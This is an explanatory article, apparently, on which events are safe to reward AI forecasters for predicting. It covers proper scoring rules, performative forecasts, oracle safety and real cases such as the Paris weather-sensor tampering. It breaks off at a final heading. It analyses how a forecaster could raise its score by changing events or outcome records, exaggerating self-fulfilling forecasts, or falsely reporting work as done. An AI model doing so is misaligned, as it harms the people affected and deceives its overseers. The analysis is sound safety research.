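# Which events are safe to reward an AI for predicting correctly

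## What does it mean to reward an AI for predicting correctly?

An AI forecaster answers questions about the future with probabilities. For example, a user asks whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and the system replies "70%". Once the bank has decided, someone scores the reply against the result. Developers use such scores to rank systems, award prize money and train the systems. A forecast that comes true earns the same score whether the forecaster judged the world correctly or something pushed the world towards the forecast. A system rewarded for being right may therefore have an incentive to change what happens, a problem AI safety researchers have long studied. Whether it has one depends largely on the event.

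### From question to reward

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a question from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The question was whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The forecaster reports a probability using only information from before the question date, which was 12 December 2023. The outcome becomes final on the resolution date, and a formula combines it with the reported probability. This question resolved "yes" on 14 March 2024.

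The target event is the event that the question asks about. The formula scores the prediction against an outcome record, which is the measurement, report or ruling that the scorer takes as the outcome. The record and the event usually agree, but they can differ. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, includes a test question that asked how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The AI forecaster answered 7%, partly because the country has no routine surveillance of colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. Anyone scored on that question has to predict what the statistics will show, which is slightly different from predicting how many people will be ill.

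A forecasting score can be used in different ways. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs *FutureEval*, which puts most of the site's open questions to the major AI models and ranks the models as the questions resolve. Developers can also enter their own forecasting bots for a share of $175,000 in prizes a year. In training, the reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and the questions are often ones whose answers the trainers already have.

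### Proper scoring rules

The scoring formula has to give a forecaster its highest average score for reporting the probability it believes, and not every formula does. Suppose a forecaster that reported probability *p* earned *p* points if the event happened and 1 − *p* points if it didn't. Exaggerating would then always raise its average score. If it believed the chance was 0.7, it would average 0.58 points by reporting 0.7, 0.66 by reporting 0.9 and 0.70 by reporting 1.

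A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which reporting one's true probability earns the most on average, if the report cannot affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines this using S(*p*, *q*), the average score of someone who reports *p* when the true probability is *q*. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if every report other than *q* earns less on average.

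In practice, people mostly use two strictly proper scoring rules. Let *y* be the recorded outcome, with 1 meaning the event happened and 0 meaning it did not.

- The Brier reward is −(*p* − *y*)². It runs from 0, for a confident forecast that proves right, to −1, for a confident forecast that proves wrong. Always answering 50% earns −0.25. Many publications leave out the minus sign and treat the result as an error, so that lower is better.
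- The log reward is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), which is simply the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is much harsher on extreme mistakes: a forecaster that reports 0% for an event that then happens loses an infinite amount. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard training objective for large language models is this same rule with the sign reversed.

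The table compares a forecaster's expected rewards for reporting a chance of 0.7, which it believes, and for overstating it as 0.9. The log rewards use natural logarithms.

| Rule and report | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Average at a true belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, report 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier, report 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Log, report 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
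| Log, report 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The bolder report earns more in the likelier case, but on average that gain is smaller than the loss in the other case. The same holds for other numbers, because the average Brier reward equals −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second term depends only on *q*, so the report can't change it as long as *q* stays fixed.

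The argument depends on that last condition. Oesterheld and colleagues note that earlier work on scoring rules assumed that predictions do not influence the events they are about. If reporting 0.9 raised the chance of the event to 0.9, the average Brier reward for that report would be −0.09, well above the −0.21 for an honest report when the chance was fixed.

### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

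This worry was mostly theoretical when AI forecasts were poor and few people read them. By the end of 2026, the best systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the site put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. Luck can have a large effect on a contest of only fifty questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) made a larger comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically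 significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar picture on an absolute scale. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and one that always says 50% would score 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported 68.9 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Even the top scores are far from perfect. A forecaster who assigned 68.9% to a series of events that all then happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a squared error (Brier score) of about 0.097. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison in *AI models have likely reached parity with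 superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them to today's questions.

There is less evidence on other kinds of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this party wins, will the stock market crash?) than on ordinary ones.

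People already use these systems to trade and to inform themselves. Astral Codex Ten relays one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. The forecast about respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might have needed weeks and thousands of dollars. Bright Line Watch, an academic group that surveys experts on the state of American democracy, published forecasts from three AI companies next to those of its experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Businesses and governments may well start using AI forecasts too. Each new reader with money or authority gives a forecast another way to affect the event it predicts.

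### The oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The idea is older than the AI systems that now forecast well. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that an oracle is attractive because it makes predictions without autonomously pursuing goals, so it could be safer than an AI that acts in the world and still be useful for many purposes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain that confinement alone does not make an oracle safe, because people still read its answers and act on them. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and release brings the maximum reward. Such an oracle gives that answer whatever the question. They assume this as a safety margin, reasoning that a design that holds in the hardest case will also hold in easier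 ones. The assumption is not evidence about how any existing system behaves. The basic problem arises even when an answer makes its own prediction only slightly more likely to come true.

Today's AI forecasters are not oracles in the strict sense. Most consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process with search tools and helper agents. Two minutes into the question about colds, the system had launched three helpers and read sixteen websites. Reading is almost always harmless, but a system with an internet connection may be able to do more than read.

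### Three routes to a higher score

A forecaster can legitimately improve its score by gathering more evidence and reasoning better. It could also improve its score in one of three ways without getting better at forecasting.

One way a forecaster can affect an outcome is through the forecast itself. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. A high predicted probability can help cause the run. This effect depends on readers taking the forecaster seriously, so a record of accurate predictions increases its influence on later questions. Lee and colleagues, who argue for training forecasters on a far larger scale, list self-fulfilling predictions among the problems the field will have to solve.

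A forecaster can also make its prediction come true through its other actions. A purchasing system that has predicted a late delivery could cause the delay by sending the supplier a confusing change to the order. This can work even if nobody reads the forecast, as long as the system has tools that can affect the event. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Harford is concerned about the powerful companies that control forecasting systems, but a system that can act could also bring about the outcome it predicted.

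The remaining route is to change the record of the outcome rather than the event. For example, a forecaster that predicted low pollution could interfere with the sensor. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal works only as long as nobody can manipulate the automated system that checks the answers. Human bettors have already tried something similar. Astral Codex Ten mentions people who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made them lose their bets, and calls such cases rare. Bettors more often exploit a gap between the wording of a question and its obvious meaning. This is a nuisance for anyone who wants to learn about the event, but these bettors are only predicting the record accurately, without changing anything in the world.

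The routes can also combine. For example, a well-known forecast may sway an official who has to rule on an ambiguous question.

### What "safe to reward" means

It is safe to reward a forecaster for predicting an event if the forecaster cannot raise its expected reward by changing the world. The world includes the record of the outcome, so an event that no one can influence is still unsafe if the forecaster can alter the report of it. Research that only improves the forecaster's estimate does not count as changing the world.

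Whether an event meets the definition depends on the forecaster and the reward rule. Whether a small company will still be in business next year may be a safe question for a student's bot whose forecasts nobody reads, but not for a system that the company's lenders consult before they renew a loan.

The definition also concerns what would increase the reward, not what a particular system will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke, like Oesterheld and colleagues, reason about a forecaster that maximises its expected reward. A real model may not maximise reward so consistently, and may never act on an opportunity that the reward rule offers. But if an event is safe to reward, one does not have to rely on the model leaving such opportunities unused.

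An event can meet the definition in two ways. Write *q* again for the probability that the outcome record will say "yes".

*The forecaster has no influence.* An event is exogenous if *q* stays the same whatever the forecaster says or does. Whether a distant star flares tonight is exogenous, provided the forecaster can't affect the observatory's log either. Because *q* is fixed, the calculation in the table applies, and an honest forecast earns the most reward.

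*The forecaster has nothing to gain.* Here the forecaster may influence *q*, but its reward does not rise when it does. A fixed reward for every forecast would achieve this, but it would also remove any reason to forecast well. Armstrong and O'Rourke face the same problem with an oracle that its operators switch off before anyone reads the answer. The oracle has no motive to manipulate its readers, but it has no motive to help them either. It is difficult to find a reward that depends on the quality of the forecast but not on what the forecast causes. Their solution is to reward the oracle only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden.

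The distinction matters because the two kinds of safety fail for different reasons. A forecaster that can't influence an event may become able to, without any change to the reward, for example when a newspaper starts to print its forecasts or a developer gives it a new tool. A lack of gain from influencing the event can survive such changes, but only if the reward rule works as its designers intended and the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. Even then, the forecaster can cause harm by accident, since publishing a 90% forecast of a bank run can cause the run even if the forecaster gains nothing from it.

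## Why would a forecaster paid for accuracy change the event?

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy scores higher on events that are easier to predict. Under the Brier reward, an honest forecaster that knows the true probability averages −0.25 on a fair coin toss and −0.09 on an event with a 90% chance. More thought won't improve its average on the coin toss, but loading the coin could. If it can influence a shipment, a product launch or a vote, it could likewise raise its average by making the outcome more predictable.

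### Why predictable events pay more

Let G(*q*) be the average score of an honest report when the true probability is *q*, which is S(*q*, *q*) in the earlier notation. For the Brier reward, G(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*). For the log reward, G(*q*) = *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*). Both curves are U-shaped, with their lowest point at 0.5, and reach zero, the best possible score, at 0 and 1.

G bends upwards under every strictly proper rule. For any fixed report, say 0.7, the average score is *q* times the reward if the event happens plus (1 − *q*) times the reward if it doesn't, so its graph against *q* is a straight line. Under a proper rule, the honest report has the highest average score at each *q*, so G is the upper edge of the lines for all possible reports. Such an edge can only bend upwards, which makes G convex. If the rule is strictly proper, each line touches the edge at a single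 point, so G has no straight stretches and is strictly convex.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) sets out the general theorem and its converse, that any strictly convex G gives a strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, the reward is G(*p*) + (1 − *p*)G′(*p*) if the event happens and G(*p*) − *p*G′(*p*) if it doesn't, where G′ is the slope of G. Using the Brier curve as G gives the Brier reward.

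Choosing a different proper rule therefore can't make a forecaster indifferent to the event's probability, *q*. Suppose the forecaster can set *q* anywhere between two values. A strictly convex curve is never flat over a range, and its highest point on the range is at one of the ends. The forecaster gains by moving *q* to the better end if it starts between them, or by stopping anything else from moving it away if it is already there.

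The table shows what a forecaster gains on average when it changes the true probability and then reports the new probability honestly.

| Change in the true probability | Gain under Brier | Gain under log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

Under these two rules, the forecaster earns more when the event is more predictable, whichever way it goes. A system that forecasts whether a shipment will arrive on time earns as much by ensuring that it is late as by ensuring that it is on time, and delaying it is usually easier. A forecaster with only slight influence does best by pushing towards the outcome that is already more likely. It has almost no incentive to intervene near even odds, because moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.0001 to the average Brier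 reward, compared with 0.008 for moving it from 0.9 to 0.91.

The same curve also makes research worthwhile. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and the forecaster can read a document that is equally likely to move its estimate to 0.9 or 0.1. Reading it raises the forecaster's expected score from −0.25 to −0.09, a gain of 0.16 points. Pushing the event's probability to 0.9 would gain the same amount. If G were flat, neither research nor interference would raise the score, so a developer who wants to reward research has to deal with interference without flattening the curve.

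### When interference is worth the cost

A forecaster profits from changing an event when the gain in points, multiplied by the payment per point, exceeds the cost of changing it. If each Brier point is worth $1,000, raising an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns the forecaster an extra $160 on average. Paying someone $100 to do it would therefore be profitable, but paying $200 would not.

This assumes that the forecaster plans the interference before it reports. Once it has submitted a forecast *p*, its average score follows one of the straight lines, which has a slope of 2*p* − 1 for the Brier reward. A forecaster that has reported 0.9 gains 0.008 for each percentage point the event becomes more likely, and loses the same amount for each point it becomes less likely. One that has reported 0.5 gains nothing from changing the event's probability. A confident forecast therefore gives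 the forecaster a stake in one outcome, much as a bet does.

*Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, a post on GreaterWrong, applies the same comparison to betting. Its example is a person who would change an outcome in exchange for $500. The market works as a forecasting tool if a trader can win less than $500 from it, but if more is available, a trader can buy shares, pay the $500 and still profit. The person who takes the money does not need to know that the market exists. A forecaster's influence therefore includes whatever it can pay or persuade other people to do. A bigger market also gives traders more reason to cheat, as well as more reason to do careful research.

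Some outcomes are very easy to bring about. *Des sénateurs démocrates s'inquiètent des paris sur les incendies de forêt* (Carter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 nine Democratic senators warned the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that oversees prediction markets, that contracts on wildfires could encourage arson. They asked for measures to ban such contracts. Anyone with a match can start a fire, but it is hard to guarantee that there won't be one, so the fire is the outcome to worry about even if the reward treats both outcomes alike.

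### Paying extra for the good outcome

Even if the incentive to change the event can't be removed, it may be possible to keep it from encouraging harmful actions. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) start with two examples. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether it will release a product successfully may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, meaning whoever pays for the forecasts, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules that have this property.

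A simple example is the Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 point if the good event happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report still earns the most. The curve becomes G(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*) + *q* = *q*², which rises from 0 to 1, so the forecaster never gains by making the good event less likely. This holds even after it submits its forecast, because the slope of its line is now 2*p*, which is never negative.

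A smaller bonus would not be enough. With half a point, the curve would still slope downwards below 0.25, so a forecaster that gave a product launch a 20% chance would gain by preventing it. Under the log reward, no finite bonus is large enough for every report. A forecaster that reports 0.1% scores 6.9 points less if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the difference grows without limit for lower reports. An organiser who wanted to keep the log reward could restrict reports to between 1% and 99%, which would require a bonus of about 4.6.

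These bonuses become expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that the worst-case payout of a principal-aligned mechanism, relative to one without this protection, must grow in proportion to the number of forecasters. The market scoring rule, a common type of prediction market, shows where the extra cost comes from. Forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast, and each receives the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. The intermediate scores cancel, so with the Brier reward and a starting forecast of 50%, the organiser pays at most 0.25 points in total, however many people take part.

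A bonus built into the score also cancels out, so someone who has lowered the shared forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 still does better if the good event doesn't happen. The organiser has to pay each forecaster a separate bonus of up to 2 points to cover the most extreme revisions. With ten forecasters, that could come to 20 points.

The organiser could cut this bill by shrinking all the rewards, but forecasters would then have less reason to think. Shi and colleagues therefore measure how much incentive a rule provides, using a definition they corrected in an erratum. A rule provides incentive *c* if, for every fixed answer a lazy forecaster might give, there is some true probability at which an honest forecaster would earn at least *c* more. The Brier reward provides an incentive of 0.25, because the safest lazy answer is 50%, which earns 0.25 points less than an honest answer when the event is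 certain.

When the reward is only a number in a training program, overpayment costs no money. The more serious problem is that someone must specify which outcome is good. A company can do this for its own product launch. For an election or a central bank's decision, the people who run the forecaster may disagree about which outcome is good, or it may be wrong for them to use the forecaster to promote the one they prefer.

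The bonus also increases the reward for securing the good outcome by bad means. Raising that outcome's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.56 points instead of 0.16. A forecaster could skip the safety tests to get a product released on time, or falsify the record of the release. The event is still not safe to reward in the strict sense, because the forecaster gains by changing the world, though only in a direction that someone has approved.

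### Forecasting one's own work

The problem is especially direct when forecasters predict their own actions. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) consider a software worker who knows roughly how long a task will take, and a manager who uses that knowledge to predict the completion date. The worker also decides how hard to work, which affects that date.

Suppose the reward is minus the squared error in days. The prediction was six days, but the worker could finish in four. Finishing in four days earns −4, while waiting until day six earns 0, the maximum. The manager and worker can also plan this together by predicting a late date and working slowly enough to meet it.

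Bacon and colleagues identify a family of rules that reward both accurate predictions and best effort. For tasks that take at most ten days, one such rule is −20*x* + 2*xm* − *m*², where *m* is the predicted time and *x* is the actual time. The best prediction is still the average time the forecaster expects. But after a prediction of six days, finishing in four earns −68 and waiting until day six earns −84, so the forecaster no longer gains by delaying. In effect, the rule penalises time as well as error. It is closely related to the bonus for the good event, and Bacon and colleagues note that their result would also follow from a generalised version of the theorem by Shi and colleagues.

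Their model assumes that a worker can report a finished task as unfinished, but can't report an unfinished task as finished. An AI agent that forecasts how long its own programming job will take is in the worker's position, but it may be able to report the job as done when it isn't. In that case, a charge for time would encourage false reports of completion.

### The Paris temperature sensor

In April 2026 someone appears to have made money by changing a record instead of an event. Polymarket offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them using one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. Bettors can do little about the weather in Paris, but anyone next to a thermometer can easily warm it.

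The temperature reading averaged 18°C during the afternoon of 6 April. At around 7 p.m. it suddenly rose to 22°C, then dropped back. A Polymarket user who had bet on 22°C won $14,000, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

The second spike, on 15 April, was stranger. The temperature reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and had fallen to 16.9°C when it climbed to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, as Insurance Journal reported in *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The humidity reading plunged at about the same time, as it would if something had heated the air around the instrument. Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the contracts for the two days, with more than twice the usual amount on each.

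One anonymous trader bet $119 that the day's high would be above 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The odds were about 180 to 1, which implies a probability of roughly half a per cent. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times as large as the trader's typical bet and that no other weather station in the area had recorded the temperature spike. The trader later deleted the account.

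Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and alerted Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically under specific weather conditions and therefore monitors the station. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" in a statement that Engadget quotes in *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. People on weather and betting forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but as of these reports in late April, the police had not confirmed a cause or publicly named a suspect.

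Engadget found no indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings. From 19 April Polymarket settled its Paris bets with data from Le Bourget airport instead. NPR describes the new source as a single device too, so the change did not add a second reading that could expose a false one. In July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). It is unclear whether the sensor case contributed to that decision.

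If the suspicions are right, the culprit also put other people at risk to win the bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors in it can be dangerous. A forecaster can profit from interfering even when the total harm is far larger than the prize, because harm to other people doesn't reduce the forecaster's profit.

Polymarket has made some other contracts more expensive to manipulate by changing how it records their outcomes. If a bet depends on the price of a cryptocurrency at a single moment, a trader can win by pushing the price for a few seconds with a large order. In August 2026 Polymarket adopted a time-weighted average price for markets on seven cryptocurrencies to limit manipulation (Carter, 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). With a one-minute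 average, for instance, raising the price by $60 for one second would move the result by only $1. To move the result by $60, the trader would have to hold the price up for the whole minute. Averaging doesn't reduce the prize, however, so a large enough market could still be worth manipulating.

### Traders who decide the outcome

The people who know most about an event are often the people who decide it. For example, Chakraborty and Das (2014) point out in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* that a congressional staffer may know how an important vote will go and also be able to influence it. They study this situation with a two-player game, which they analyse more fully in their later paper *Trading On A Rigged Game*.

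The game resembles a market on the ratings that students give an instructor. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, good or bad, about the instructor. The market opens at 0.5. Alice trades first and moves the price, and then Bob may or may not trade. Afterwards both vote 0 or 1, and the average of their votes is the outcome. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous price. If Bob doesn't trade, he votes according to his signal.

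Once Alice has raised the price, she earns more by voting 1, whatever her signal was. Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier reward here, and she has raised the price to 0.7. Bob can infer that she will vote 1. If he also votes 1, the outcome is 1 and he earns 0.09 by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the outcome is 0.5 and he earns only 0.04 by moving the price to 0.5, so he votes with her. If she had raised the price to 0.8, the two amounts would swap and he would vote against her.

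If Alice thinks Bob is likely enough to trade, she moves the price to the break-even point of 0.75, Bob moves it to 1, and both vote 1. Alice takes three-quarters of the profit and Bob takes the rest. They don't have to speak to each other or vote honestly. The final price matches the outcome perfectly but gives very little information about the instructor.

The market becomes more informative if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Alice then has to predict his honest vote, and she sets the price equal to the outcome she expects. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal was good, she chooses the collusive price unless the chance that he won't trade is above about 95%.

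The model leaves out something important, because a player loses nothing by voting. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies two employees who work on a project and trade on whether it will succeed. Each week they choose between high and low effort, and high effort brings them a net loss or gain outside the market. If that loss or gain lies within a suitable range, both employees work as they would without the market and report their beliefs honestly. If high and low effort are equally attractive, the market can distort both their work and their reports.

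The proof covers only two and four rounds of trading and makes simplifying assumptions about how the employees interpret each other's forecasts. Still, it helps explain why many prediction markets work well even though some traders have influence. Most people care more about keeping their job or which candidate wins than about a small bet. This is consistent with Di and colleagues' remark in 2019 that nobody had yet shown the worry about voters and employees to have any merit in practice. In the Paris case, by contrast, the suspect was probably an outsider who had no reason to care about the thermometer reading apart from the bet.

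### From bettors to AI forecasters

The shape of G depends on the scoring rule, so it is the same for a person and an AI, but the effort and risk of interfering can be very different. Someone who tampers with a weather station has to travel there and risks arrest. An AI rewarded only for accuracy loses no reward by interfering unless its developers include a penalty, and sending a misleading email may take it a fraction of a second. However, most AI systems can't physically tamper with a weather station, and a model that can only output predictions has few means of interfering. A commenter makes this point in a LessWrong discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*. It applies less to forecasters that have tools or money, and a forecast can also change events because people read it.

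A forecaster's incentive to change the event also depends on how it is rewarded. The Paris trader made so much money because almost nobody else expected a higher temperature. An AI scored on its own would have gained almost nothing from the same trick, because honestly reporting a 0.5% chance would already have earned it about −0.005 on average under the Brier reward, and making the event certain would have raised this only to zero. Under a market scoring rule, however, someone who moved the price from 0.5% to 100% and made the event happen would earn about 0.99 points.

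Scoring a forecaster individually therefore rewards making uncertain events predictable, while paying forecasters relative to one another also rewards making surprising events happen. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, everyone else expects Bob to win an election, so a predictor could bribe him to drop out and then bet on Alice. AI systems that trade on betting sites face the same incentive as human bettors. They can choose their bets, so they can look for the outcomes that are easiest to change, whereas a model in training has to answer the questions its developers select.

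Evidence about human motives is harder to apply to AI systems. Bettors want money and know which outcome will bring it, whereas a trained model may not pursue its reward so consistently. Cases of human cheating show what the incentive can lead people to do, but not how many AI systems will respond to it.

An AI might also care about the outcome for reasons unrelated to its score. Boutilier considers a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the mayor moves a ceremony indoors, and so is tempted to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the mayor knows the size of the kickback, he can adjust the forecaster's payment to cancel it exactly. If he knows it only approximately, the exaggeration is still limited. Under the Brier reward, for example, a forecaster with at most 0.01 points to gain from misleading the mayor will misstate the probability by no more than 0.1. But Boutilier's method requires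 some bounds on what the forecaster wants, and developers have no reliable way to obtain them for an AI whose preferences emerged from training.

Checking whether the forecasts were accurate cannot reveal interference, because successful interference makes them more accurate. The final price in Chakraborty and Das's collusive game is exactly right. In Paris, the winning bets agreed with the official reading, and the evidence against that reading was a sudden fall in humidity and normal temperatures at nearby stations.

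## What happens when the forecast itself changes the event?

A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it is about, as the newspaper's prediction of a bank run does. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that more than one such forecast can be valid. A trusted oracle could predict that share prices will rise or that they will fall, and traders would make either prediction come true.

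Let f(*p*) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced *p*. If readers ignore the forecast, f(*p*) is the same for every *p*. An honest fixed point is a forecast for which f(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct after everyone has heard it.

Economists once doubted that a public forecast could be correct if it influenced the event. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this doubt to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because publishing them could make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a correct public forecast can exist. If f(*p*) is the probability of a yes-or-no event after a forecast of *p* is published, and f has no jumps, then its graph runs from the left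 side of a square to the right side and must meet the diagonal, where f(*p*) = *p* and the forecast is correct. But a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may still prefer a different forecast.

### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose a website forecasts whether a concert will sell out, and a high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets. If the website announces a probability *p*, the chance of a sellout becomes f(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The honest fixed point is 0.6, because announcing 60% makes the chance exactly 60%. The table shows the forecaster's average reward if it announces something higher.

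| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Average Brier reward | Average log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.23 | −0.653 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.21 | −0.655 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −∞ |

Under the Brier reward, a forecast of 100% scores highest on average. This forecast raises the chance that the concert sells out from 60% to 80%, so it is still wrong by 20 percentage points. Under the log reward, a forecast of about 82% scores highest on average, and it makes the real chance 71%.

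When the forecast changes the event, both parts of the average Brier reward, the penalty for misreporting and the penalty for unpredictability, depend on the forecast. Announcing 61% instead of 60% makes the forecast wrong by half a percentage point, which lowers the reward by 0.000025. It also makes the event slightly more predictable, which raises the reward by about 0.001. The misreporting penalty is tiny for a small exaggeration because the error is squared, whereas the gain from predictability is roughly proportional to the exaggeration.

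Readers could detect this kind of manipulation by checking the website's record. They would find that its 100% forecasts came true only 80% of the time, and might then take them less seriously. Some researchers have modelled this loss of trust, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field. But readers need a long record to notice an error of a few percentage points, and one dramatic forecast can do its damage before there is any record to check.

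In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Under their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% is a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate once announced. But the AI earns the highest Brier reward by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. Its average reward is then −0.054, compared with −0.09 for announcing 10%, in which case the bank would probably have survived.

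### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. In terms of the curve G from the previous section, the average reward for announcing *p* is G(*p*) + G′(*p*)(f(*p*) − *p*). At the best forecast between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

*p* − f(*p*) = f′(*p*) × G′(*p*) / G″(*p*).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(*p*) is the forecast's influence, or how much the event's probability changes per small change in the forecast. The rest of the right side depends only on the scoring rule. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there. For the Brier and log rewards, G is flat only at 50%.

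Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response curve f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the forecast that earns the most is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. They also show that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a response curve under which a different forecast earns more. This holds even if the curve has no other fixed point and the world dampens the forecaster's influence. The exception is a forecast of 0% or 100% that makes itself true, which earns a perfect score.

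The same formula gives a limit on the error. If changing the forecast by one percentage point never moves the event's probability by more than *L* points, the forecast with the highest reward is wrong by at most 0.5*L* under the Brier reward and about 0.22*L* under the log reward. With *L* = 0.1, the limits are 5 and 2.2 percentage points, so a forecaster with little influence stays fairly accurate. With *L* = 0.5, as in the concert example, the limit under the log reward is 11 points, almost exactly the error in that example.

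For yes-or-no events, an unusual scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose G grows exponentially, so that G′/G″ is the same small number everywhere. If that number is 1/50, the best forecast in the concert example is 62% and the resulting chance is 61%. But the penalty for a given error is about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained this way might learn very little about forecasting events with chances near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence.

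They also simulated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and the Brier reward, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. The responses were randomly generated rather than based on real readers, so the errors in practice could be much smaller or larger.

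### Warnings that prevent what they predict

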